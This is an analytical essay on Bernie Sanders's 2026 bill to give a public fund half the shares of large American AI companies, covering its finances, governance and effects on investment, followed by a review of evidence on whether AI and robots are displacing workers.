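Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the US Senate on 18 June. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the public budget or to citizens. The bill's fund would own half of every large American AI company.

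The bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, chips and other AI computing equipment, advanced robots, or AI models above a certain size. These include OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would get 90 days to split off their AI business, and only that part would pay the tax.

Companies would pay in new shares. In an example from American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a company with 100 shares creates another 100 and gives them to the government. A founder with 20 shares goes from owning 20% of the company to owning 10%. The company loses no cash or equipment, so its existing shareholders bear the whole cost. Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but a company that issued more shares later would have to give the fund an equal number each time.

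The fund's shares would carry votes. Half the votes can block any decision that needs a majority, and would usually win, because some private shareholders never vote. The fund would get as many board seats as its shares allow. Its directors could put workers, safety, competition or the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

A seven-member commission would cast the votes. The president would appoint its members with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could dismiss members only for serious failings. One member would represent labour, but neither unions nor workers would choose that person.

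The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. In August, BillTrack50's tracking page, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), still showed one sponsor and no further action. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

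### What $1,000 a year would replace

The senator's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, promises everyone in America more than $1,000 a year to start with. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, which on $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 343 million people. That would cover the promised payments but leave nothing for the health care, education and housing that the fund is also supposed to finance.

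The $7 trillion figure is less certain. People's Policy Project, a left-wing American think tank that supports the plan, estimates the transfer at just over $1 trillion, which would pay about $150 a person, but it counts only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI business. The bill's definition is much wider, and half of Nvidia alone would add about $2.5 trillion, so the higher figure fits the bill better. The press release doesn't list the companies included in the $7 trillion.

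If share prices halved, the payment would fall to about $510. The bill bases each year's payout on the fund's average value in that year, so a crash would quickly reduce what households receive. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would pay nothing for the shares, but people who had come to rely on the payments would lose income.

The median American wage was about $49,500 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so $1,020 would replace about 2% of it, or one week's pay. A family of four would get 8% of one lost wage. The fund would have to be nearly twelve times as large to pay everyone $12,000 a year, which is still a very modest basic income.

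The source of the cash is also unclear. Roll Call reported that the fund could not sell its shares and that Sanders expected to rely on company dividends. For the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, since private owners of the other half would get the same dividend per share. Many of these companies lose money. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026. In June Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter, but Lichtenberg called its profitability fragile.

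The idea for the tax came from two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they write that the fund could regularly sell shares without weakening its influence. The bill's text is closer to their reading than to Roll Call's, because it only prevents payouts from forcing a sale. But its first sale would leave the fund with less than half of the votes. If it sold a twentieth of its shares every year to cover the payout, it would own about 30% of the companies after ten years.

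Even a fund with plenty of cash would miss most of the income that moves from workers to owners. The payroll bureau saved £120,000 in wages but paid the software company only £30,000, so a fund that owned half of that company could claim at most £15,000, an eighth of the saved wages. If the software company had no competitors and charged nearly £120,000, the fund's claim could rise to nearly £60,000. The public would therefore earn most from AI companies that face little competition, although the commission is supposed to promote competition.

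A fund with shares in every large company would capture some of the gains of firms that use AI. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say a levy of 2% of the shares of all companies listed in the United States would raise $1 trillion, though they suggest it as a way to pay for reparations.

### Ownership and control

Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He compares this knowledge to Norway's oil, a public resource whose proceeds should go to the public. Dustin Guastella makes a similar argument in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* and adds that taxpayers may have to rescue the industry if the boom collapses, because AI stocks make up about a third of the stock market. In that case, he thinks taxpayers should get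 the companies. Ben Burgis, in Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI*, sees a strong case for taking more than half. He says executives who predict ruin for millions of workers can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair.

The argument from collective knowledge doesn't justify the bill very well. If AI companies owe a debt to humanity, it is hard to see why only Americans should collect it. According to Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It*, the economist Cecilia Rikap calls this a "nationalist trap" and wants international, democratic control.

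Rikap also argues that ownership is not the same as control. Commissioners with half the votes would still depend on managers to tell them what a new model can do. A company can also have power over another without owning any of it, for example by supplying computing power that the other can't do without.

*Don't Just Nationalize AI* would give people power over AI according to how deeply it affects them, rather than leaving decisions to company bosses, engineers, shareholders or elected officials. By this standard, one labour representative out of seven is far too few. But a general-purpose model affects most of the world's population, and no council could represent them all. The idea is more practical for particular uses. For example, nurses and patients could decide what AI does in their hospital.

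Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* favors purpose trusts, which hold property for a stated aim, such as cheap medicine, rather than for particular people. Different trusts could own different AI systems, so no president could take over all of them at once. Anthropic set up a purpose trust in 2023 with the power to choose some of the company's directors, while private investors kept their claim on the profits. A trust can therefore change who controls a company without giving the public any money.

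Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* rejects all of this and calls for a movement against AI. It argues that investors fund AI because it makes workers' knowledge cheaper and so weakens their bargaining power, and that public shareholders would then profit from a technology used against them. Sanders answers that the commission could block decisions that would cause widespread job losses. It could tell a company not to sell a product that replaces nurses, but that would reduce the fund's income, and a foreign company might sell the product anyway.

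The comparison with a weapon is also overstated. The machinists at Kongsberg had much more say over the same kind of machine than those at Lynn did. This supports the case for strong unions as much as for public ownership, but it suggests that a technology developed for employers need not always work against employees.

Evgeny Morozov, who writes about the politics of technology, has a more philosophical objection. In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, he argues that socialists treat technology as a neutral tool that will serve good ends once the right people own it. He mainly criticizes Benanav's design for a socialist economy, in which democratic boards choose investments by weighing goals such as free time, good work and the environment.

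Morozov thinks this gets the order wrong for AI, because people form their values partly by using it. Companies chose the chat format, and nobody voted on whether talking to chatbots should be part of everyday life. Millions of people got used to it, and it is now changing what they expect from teachers, writers and friends. A board that later asked the public what it wanted from AI would be consulting people whom AI had already changed. Morozov would rather fund many experiments by cities, co-operatives and artists, who could build their own systems and discover better uses.

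He is right that changing the shareholders would not change the product. But schools and television also shape the people who vote on them, and democracies still manage to govern both. His experiments would also need a lot of computing power, and a public fund that owned half the AI industry is one of the few realistic candidates to pay for it.

### A government that owns what it regulates

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, attacked the plan from the right. He wrote that "nationalization of AI will accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward", and warned of a Chinese-style system of social control. Some progressives share the fear. The economist Dean Baker asked why anyone on the left would want to give Trump more power over companies.

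People's Policy Project replies that presidents don't need shares to control companies. Trump's administration made Anthropic withdraw its Fable model without owning any of the company, but Trump has done little with the companies the state does own. The most important interventions the think tank cites are stopping a public power company from outsourcing some IT jobs and using the government's special share in U.S. Steel to keep a plant open.

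This shows that private ownership is a weak defence against a determined president, but not that public ownership is harmless. The think tank also praises public ownership for giving the government faster and more precise control than regulation does, and a bad president would get the same control. The bill's main protection is its limit on dismissing commissioners, and the Trump administration has challenged limits of this kind in court.

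The opposite worry is that the government would be too lenient with companies it owns. The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) that if Nvidia's value doubled, so would the public's stake in it, and officials would have a reason to weaken safety rules, tolerate monopolies and push AI into places where it doesn't belong. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute also doubts the government could stay neutral, since it buys from, taxes and investigates these companies.

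Ordinary taxes create a weaker form of the same conflict. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits. If it also owned half the shares, its claim on each dollar of profit would rise to about 60 cents.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier cite Norway, whose wealth fund owns shares in oil companies but hasn't made them greener. Norway is a weak test because its fund can't hold more than 10% of the votes in a company and exists to earn a return, whereas the American commission would have half the votes and an explicit duty to put other goals first. Voters who receive a cheque from the AI industry might still punish politicians who shrink it.

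They would instead treat money and control as separate problems. Taxes, perhaps on the energy that data centres use, would raise the money. Public institutions would develop their own AI models, which private companies would have to match to win customers. Switzerland has already built one, Apertus. Its developers are unusually open about its training data, but Nathan Sanders and Schneier admit that it can't compete with the best private models on performance, so for now it puts little pressure on the companies.

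### Would anyone still invest?

American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, thinks the bill would slow innovation. It focuses on politics in the boardroom, but the rule about later share issues may do more damage.

Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $1 billion, and the company wants to raise $100 million for a data centre. It has to give new investors shares worth $100 million and then give the fund the same number of shares for nothing. If the data centre adds $100 million to the company's value, the company is worth $1.1 billion. The fund then has $550 million, the new investors have $100 million and the original private owners have $450 million, which is $50 million less than before. The original owners would break even only if the data centre added $200 million. Private owners would therefore oppose many good investments.

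A company could avoid the problem by borrowing or reinvesting its profits, because the fund would then bear half the cost. But young AI companies have little or no profit to reinvest and depend heavily on selling shares. Congress could fix this by making the fund pay for any shares it gets after the first transfer.

Start-ups would remain a problem. An investor who puts $1 million into each of ten young companies might expect nine to fail and the stake in the tenth to be worth $20 million. If that company must hand over half its shares when its sales reach $200 million, the investor gets back only the original $10 million.

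Sanders might accept less investment, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. But in his press release he also hopes that rapid growth will one day let the fund pay for health care and housing, and the commission can't count on that growth if it slows AI down.

### Trump's version

In June, Trump said that making the public a partner in AI "would be a beautiful thing", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Altman had been promoting the idea of public stakes to Trump's administration for months.

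Their version is voluntary and much smaller. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) reports industry estimates of a 1% to 5% stake. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI later suggested 5%. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not agreed to join. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave a 5% stake and the fund followed the same payout rule, each American would get about $100 a year.

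Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect that such shares would carry no votes, and they regard the offer as a bribe to stall regulation. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, also suggests that the companies may want insurance against regulation. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that the government would have a financial stake in decisions about restricting an OpenAI model. A small stake without votes could be the worst arrangement, because it gives the government a reason to protect the companies but no say in what they do.

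### Employees, displaced workers or everyone

The payout could go to everyone, to people who lose their jobs, or to the companies' own employees. The table shows the yearly payment per person. The last row assumes that the covered companies employ a million people.

| Who gets the payout | $7 trillion fund | After share prices halve | $1 trillion fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (343 million) | $1,020 | $510 | $150 |
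| 10 million displaced workers | $35,000 | $17,500 | $5,000 |
| 97 million displaced workers | $3,600 | $1,800 | $500 |
| 1 million employees | $350,000 | $175,000 | $50,000 |

Giving the money to AI companies' employees would make a small and already well-paid group rich. Employee ownership makes more sense at firms that use AI. If the five payroll clerks had owned their bureau, each would have received £38,000 a year before automation. After renting the AI system, they would share £160,000, or £32,000 each, and each would have to work only one day a week. This is close to what Marx hoped for. But owning the firm wouldn't protect them from competition. Once rival bureaus rented the same system and prices fell, each clerk would get only £14,000.

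Worker-owners seem to protect jobs by accepting lower pay. *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* (Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi, 2006) compared Italian co-operatives with conventional firms between 1982 and 1994. Wages in the co-operatives were 14% lower and varied more, while employment varied less. Employee owners also take a bigger risk than other savers because they can lose their jobs and their savings at the same time.

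Sweden's unions wanted to reduce this risk by pooling the shares of many firms. In 1976 their main federation adopted a plan by the economist Rudolf Meidner. Every year, large companies would give union-run funds new shares worth 20% of their profits. A company whose yearly profits equalled 10% of its value would issue 2% more shares a year, so the funds would own half of it after 35 years.

Business fought the plan, and the version that the Social Democrats passed in 1983 was much weaker. Five regional funds used taxes on profits and payrolls to buy shares on the stock market, and none could hold more than 8% of a company's votes. They never owned more than a few per cent of the market, and a centre-right government abolished them after winning the 1991 election. Sweden therefore never tested Meidner's plan, but its experience suggests that a slow transfer gives opponents time to stop it.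 Sanders would take half the shares at once, though a later Congress could still sell them.

Paying only displaced workers would do the most for the people who lose most. A $7 trillion fund could replace about 70% of the median wage for ten million displaced workers, but only 7% for the 97 million that Sanders's staff estimated. Officials would also have to decide who counts as displaced. That is easy for a clerk dismissed on the day the software arrives, but a graduate whom nobody hires because of automation has lost just as much and can't prove that automation was the cause.

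A payment to everyone avoids this problem, and Sanders cites the funds in Norway and Alaska as models. Norway's fund, however, is worth more than $350,000 per Norwegian and Alaska's about $120,000 per Alaskan, compared with about $20,000 per American for his AI fund. DeHaven adds that both funds started with revenue from resources the government already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners. Norway has also limited the harm from a crash in any one industry by investing in thousands of foreign companies, while Sanders's fund would hold only AI companies.

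Norway spends its fund's returns through the government budget, while Alaska has sent some of the money directly to residents since 1982. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) found that the Alaskan payments did not reduce employment overall, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. This should reassure people who worry that free money makes others lazy, but it also means payments of this size don't free many people from work.

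The Alaskan dividend varies a lot. It was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Paying out 5% of the fund's $89 billion would come to about $6,000 per Alaskan, but most of the money now pays for state services. In 2016, when oil revenue had collapsed, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court later ruled that residents have no automatic right to it. Sanders's bill also leaves the payments to lawmakers, so a displaced clerk would own a small part of the machines but still need Congress to vote for her income every year.

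## Whether AI is displacing workers yet

Sanders, the optimists and the critics who worry about control all make predictions about jobs, which economists can now test against four years of data since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. American data show no mass displacement so far. They show young people faring worse in the occupations where AI can do the most, but nobody can yet say how much of that AI has caused.

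### What AI can do at work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model completes such tasks half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The best figure in March 2025 was about an hour. Time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued for another year, 27 hours would become roughly 270, or nearly seven working weeks.

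METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR chose its earlier tasks to capture skills needed for research and software engineering. The trend is therefore weak evidence about nursing or sales. Models also do worse when success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR staff considered none of the designs useful. That gap is narrowing, however. METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

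In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged their work by the same standards as people's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. When one Epoch researcher had earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task.

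An employer may still need people to check and redo the work of an AI system with a time horizon of 27 hours. Suppose an analyst gives the system a task that would take her 27 hours, and it gets such tasks right half the time. If she can check the result in 4 hours and redoes the failures herself, she spends 17.5 hours on the average task, which saves about a third of her time. If checking takes 15 hours, she spends 28.5 hours, which is longer than doing the task herself. A very capable model can therefore save little labour in jobs where mistakes are hard to spot. Better models will save more, because she can stop checking everything once failures are rare.

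### Low unemployment and little hiring

Job losses have come nowhere near the roughly 9.7 million a year implied by the estimate from Sanders's staff. In the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Among graduates aged 25 and over, it fell from 2.9% to 2.4%, which is hard to reconcile with widespread displacement of office workers.

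But employers were hardly hiring either. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, after growing by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. Rainey (2026) points out in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment fell that month because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. The share of adults working or looking for work fell from 62.5% to 61.8%. If the share had stayed at 62.5% and the extra people had all been looking for work, unemployment would have been about 5%.

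AI is unlikely to explain most of that difference, since people also leave the labour force to retire or study. Only 328,000 people had given up looking because they believed there was no work for them, and that number fell in November.

Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, called the report "awesomely strong" and thinks the economy has nearly run out of people to hire. Pay doesn't fit this explanation well. Hourly wages rose 3.0% over the year while prices rose 3.7%. Employers desperate for staff would presumably have offered more.

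Building AI infrastructure also creates jobs. Rainey attributes part of the recent growth in manufacturing to AI investment, and manufacturers have added 117,000 jobs since December 2025. Financial firms have cut 129,000 since May 2025. National totals combine these gains and losses, so a construction boom could temporarily hide some displacement.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from the records of the payroll company ADP, which ADP Research says cover millions of workers at thousands of companies. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used these records to group workers by age and by their occupation's exposure to AI. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, which include software development and customer support, had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. This estimate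 controls for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a lost contract.

The same economists extended the data to June 2026 in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). On a simpler measure, employment of young workers in highly exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones, up from a 15% gap in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and they found no sign of economy-wide displacement.

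The 19% measures how far young people's employment in the more exposed occupations fell relative to the less exposed ones, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. If both groups started at 100, they ended at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% below 110. About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

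Some of that growth may come from people who would otherwise have entered the exposed occupations. A student who trains as a nurse instead of a programmer lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the other, so she counts twice toward the gap between them. If the two groups were the same size, moving a tenth of the exposed workers into the other group would produce an 18% gap without leaving anyone unemployed. The study is therefore better evidence that young people are working in different occupations than that they are out of work. It also found little change in base pay, but pay within an occupation can't show whether the student earns less as a nurse than she would have as a programmer.

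Even if all the missing workers were jobless, the national figures would barely change. If 3 in every 100 American workers were under 26 and in an exposed occupation, a 19% shortfall among them would equal about 0.6% of all jobs.

### Fewer hires, few dismissals

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had mostly cut back on hiring young people and had not dismissed many more of them. This helps explain why the effect is so concentrated among young workers. If an occupation hires 100 people aged 22 every year and keeps them all, it employs 400 people aged 22 to 25. If it then starts hiring 80 a year, that number falls to 320 after four years, a drop of 20%, while the number of older workers hasn't changed.

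Any slowdown in entry-level hiring would produce this age pattern, whatever its cause. The differences between occupations are stronger evidence that AI is playing a part. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while it was flat or rising where they use it more to assist workers, especially among experienced staff.

The latest version of the study also separates codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, learned through practice. Young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, while experienced workers gained in those that depend on tacit knowledge. This makes sense if AI has learned mostly from text. But a firm that stops hiring beginners will eventually run short of people with tacit knowledge.

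### Studies that find little or nothing

*ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Fortune, 2026), by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, cites research by the Budget Lab at Yale and a study of Denmark as evidence that AI isn't yet having widespread effects on employment.

Denmark is a useful place to study AI's effect on workers because its government keeps records of nearly everyone's job and pay. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to those records. Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%.

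This is stronger evidence than a national unemployment rate because it compares people who differ in their use of AI. But the data end in 2024, when the best models could only complete much shorter tasks than they can now. Data on the earnings and hours of people who already have jobs are also unlikely to reveal a fall in entry-level hiring. The Danish and American results are compatible if AI has so far had little effect on existing workers but some effect on people trying to enter the workforce.

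### What workers say has happened to them

Dixon commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 1,250 employed American adults between 30 July and 4 August 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, about 6% had found a job that did not exist before AI, and about 9% had received a promotion they thought was related to AI. Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist, was surprised by how few had lost jobs to AI.

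SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) calculates that three per cent would be about 4.9 million American workers, with a margin of error from 3.4 to 6.5 million. But the estimate rests on fewer than forty respondents. If one person in a hundred ticked the wrong box, that alone could account for a third of it.

The survey also reached only people who had a job. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 workers lose their jobs to AI, and 30 of them have found new ones by the time of the survey. The survey can reach the 980 people in work, of whom 30, or 3.1%, report losing a job to AI, although the true figure is 5%. The survey misses more displaced workers when new jobs are harder to find, so the share reporting a loss could fall even as conditions worsened. It would also miss most graduates whom nobody hired, since they had no job to lose.

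This makes the comparison between losses and gains unfair. Anyone who holds a job created by AI is employed and so could be in the sample, while many people who lost a job to AI could not. One worker's promotion also doesn't replace the job another worker lost.

Including the missing people wouldn't change the result enough to show mass displacement, though. The United States had 6.9 million unemployed people in November. If a quarter of them had lost their jobs to AI, the share of the labour force that had lost a job to AI since 2023 would rise from about 3% to about 4%.

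Workers may not know why they lost a job either. SmarterArticles describes a Gallup survey of 23,717 employed adults in February 2026, in which 1% of those who had been through a layoff named AI or automation as the main reason and 15% named restructuring. In a commercial survey of 1,000 laid-off workers by ResumeGenius in July, 53% believed that AI or automation had contributed, but only 22% said their employer had confirmed it. The second sample is less reliable, and "contributed" is a much weaker claim than "main reason". Some of the difference may also come from wording, because an employer that reorganises a department around AI can truthfully call it a restructuring.

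### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), *Challenger Report*, puts the total for November at 75,321, up 71% from October. Employers attributed 20,992 of these cuts to AI, more than sixteen times October's figure, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). This brought the AI-attributed total for the year to 142,393, up 160% from the same period of 2025.

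A few large companies can move the monthly count of announced job cuts a long way, so its sixteenfold rise between October and November does not mean that AI became sixteen times better at replacing people. Large companies also often announce cuts years ahead. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. Many of the workers covered by such announcements still have their jobs, and some will leave before anyone dismisses them.

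Nearly ten million American workers lose their jobs to downsizing or closures in a normal year. The job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 equal only about 1.5% of that number.

Over the same months, total announced job cuts fell by 41%. Much of the drop came from the government, which had made unusually large cuts in 2025, but cuts announced by other employers also fell by more than a fifth. If AI were adding many layoffs to the usual ones, the total should have risen. This suggests that some employers now give AI as the reason for cuts they would have made anyway.

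Employers have a motive to blame layoffs on AI, because it makes them look ahead of the competition rather than as if they mistakenly hired too many people. *AI & Jobs*, a review by the American advocacy group TechEquity, says many layoffs attributed to AI had nothing to do with machines replacing workers. It says companies were correcting for over-hiring during the pandemic or trying to impress investors, and that their earnings calls and financial filings show this, often in the same quarter as the executives' statements about AI.

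The charge is plausible for technology companies, which have announced 178,450 job cuts this year, more than any other industry. It is less obviously true of the latest announcements. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that counts the cuts, said that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI and connecting it to long-term plans for how people will do the work. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons in November, their highest monthly total on record.

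Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports advice from Challenger and the labour data firm Lightcast that an employer's plan must name the work that AI changes. Readers can use the same test to judge announcements that blame AI for job cuts. An insurer that says software now reads claim forms, and cuts the people who used to read them, is more believable than one that announces an "AI transformation" and cuts every department by a tenth.

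Honest announcements would still miss most of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. No company issues a press release about the graduates it didn't hire.

### How the method shapes the answer

TechEquity reviewed 28 of the publications on AI and jobs most cited in news articles and opinion pieces. Thirteen found that AI is causing or will cause significant displacement, thirteen found the effect unclear, and two found that new jobs and opportunities would make up for any losses.

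More than half of the thirteen pessimistic studies used an AI model to rate whether AI could do each task in an occupation, as Sanders's staff did to reach 97 million. In some cases, the model was rating its own abilities. TechEquity objects that neither a model nor a non-expert can judge work in a real office well, and that the tasks in a job depend on one another. The studies with uncertain conclusions used a wider range of data, including data from workers and from companies that had adopted AI.

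TechEquity concludes that the most rigorous studies are also the most uncertain. This is broadly right, but its count of thirteen against thirteen doesn't mean the evidence is evenly divided. The first group mixes studies of what AI is doing now with forecasts of what it will do, and a forecast that AI will displace many workers by 2035 doesn't conflict with a finding that its effect in 2026 is unclear. TechEquity also chose studies because they were well known, and alarming results attract more attention, so the proportions are a poor guide to the research as a whole.

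Exposure scores can still be useful for sorting occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used them only for that, then counted workers on payrolls. If the scores were random, the exposed and unexposed groups would contain the same mix of jobs and their employment would grow at the same rate, so random errors in the scores would tend to hide a gap. A systematic error could produce a gap that AI didn't cause, because exposed occupations are mostly office jobs, which have had other troubles since 2022.

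### Other explanations for the gap

High interest rates are one of those troubles. Companies that borrow to grow, or depend on investors who could earn more elsewhere, stop recruiting when rates rise, and many of them employ programmers and marketers. American rates were rising fast when ChatGPT came out, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggests they may still be holding back hiring. But the gap for young workers remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for exposure to rate increases, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked.

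Over-hiring is harder to defend as a full explanation. Technology firms recruited heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. If that were the whole cause, the relative position of exposed young workers should have fallen to its pre-pandemic level and stopped. It had roughly returned to that level by November 2022 and has fallen a long way since. The gap also remains when the three economists exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

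Differences in education are a more serious problem for the AI explanation. The gap shrinks when the comparison is between young people with similar education, so part of it may reflect a harder job market for graduates in general. The low unemployment rate for graduates doesn't rule this out, because it covers only people aged 25 and over, which excludes most of the young people being compared.

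The timing also fits poorly with AI as the cause. Researchers using other American and British data have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI, but SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, dates these falls from 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, and hardly any employer could have reorganised around it by then. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. They add that the gaps are larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys, and that estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the details of the method.

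AI has probably caused part of the gap. Interest rates and over-hiring don't explain why jobs disappeared where AI automates tasks and held up where it assists people, or why the gap kept growing into 2026. AI is unlikely to have caused all 19 points, because the gap started early and education also had an effect.

### What would settle it

Researchers would need to know which firms began using AI, when, and for which tasks. CFi.CN mentions research showing that large companies that adopt AI lay off relatively more people, and that workers early in their careers are more affected. But a company that already plans to cut costs may buy AI for that purpose. It would be better to compare similar firms that got the same tool at different times for reasons unrelated to their finances, such as the supplier releasing it in one country first. If the early users then hired fewer beginners while producing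 as much as before, AI would be the likely cause.

Later data may also help distinguish between the explanations. If interest rates fall and exposed young workers catch up again, high rates were probably the main problem. If the gap keeps widening and reaches people in their thirties who do the same kind of work, AI becomes the much more likely cause. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* now updates the payroll figures every month, so either change should be visible early.

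None of this would test premise 3, that new work won't absorb the people machines replace. To test it, researchers would have to follow the young people who didn't become programmers or customer service agents and find out what they do instead and what it pays. They should also watch the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, since few people of that age are retired or studying full time. If Sanders is right, that share will fall and stay down while the economy keeps growing.

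## Whether robots can take over physical work

A clerk displaced by software can still become a carer, a roofer or a warehouse worker as long as employers hire people for those jobs. Mass joblessness would therefore require capable robots as well as capable software.

Without robots, the main danger for physical workers would be competition from office workers moving into physical jobs. If 20 office workers joined every 100 physical workers and employers spent no more on physical work than before, average pay would fall by about 17%. But AI could also increase that spending by making other people richer. In the earlier example of an economy that needs equal hours of design and building, wages doubled when machines could do only the design, and fell back once machines could build too.

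### What industrial robots did to American workers

Industrial robots are programmable machines that can do several manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packing, without an operator. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) studied how these robots affected local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007, when the country added about one robot per thousand workers.

The two economists calculated each area's exposure to robots from the industries it had before the robots came. Comparing places with many and few robots could mislead, because a struggling factory may buy robots to cut its costs. If carmakers add ten robots per thousand workers and other industries add none, a town with 20% of its workers in carmaking has an exposure of 2, and a town with 2% has an exposure of 0.2. To exclude purely American causes, the economists used how fast robots had spread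 through the same industries in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them.

Each extra robot reduced local employment by about six people. Some of the lost jobs were in construction, shops and personal services, where dismissed factory workers might have looked for work. The national loss was smaller, at about 3.3 jobs per robot, because other areas gained from cheaper goods and higher profits. This figure depends on a model of trade between areas. One more robot per thousand workers also lowered wages nationally by about 0.42%. Other kinds of machinery and computers had no such effect.

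Studies of other countries have more mixed results. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that Graetz and Michaels compared industries across countries and found that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced the employment of low-skilled workers. Dauth and colleagues found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that robots also reduced factory jobs in Germany, but new service jobs made up for the loss. Existing factory workers were no more likely to be displaced. Factory jobs fell because factories created fewer new ones for young people entering the labour market. This pattern resembles the recent fall in entry-level hiring in American offices.

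### Robots in factories and on roads

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11%, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The number in use grew by only about 410,000, so almost a third of the new robots replaced old ones. China installed 354,000 and the United States almost 38,500. If each robot installed in the United States still eliminated 3.3 jobs, the total would be about 127,000 jobs, or 0.08% of US employment. Sanders's staff forecast losses of 9.7 million jobs a year, which would require robots that can do much more than weld and paint.

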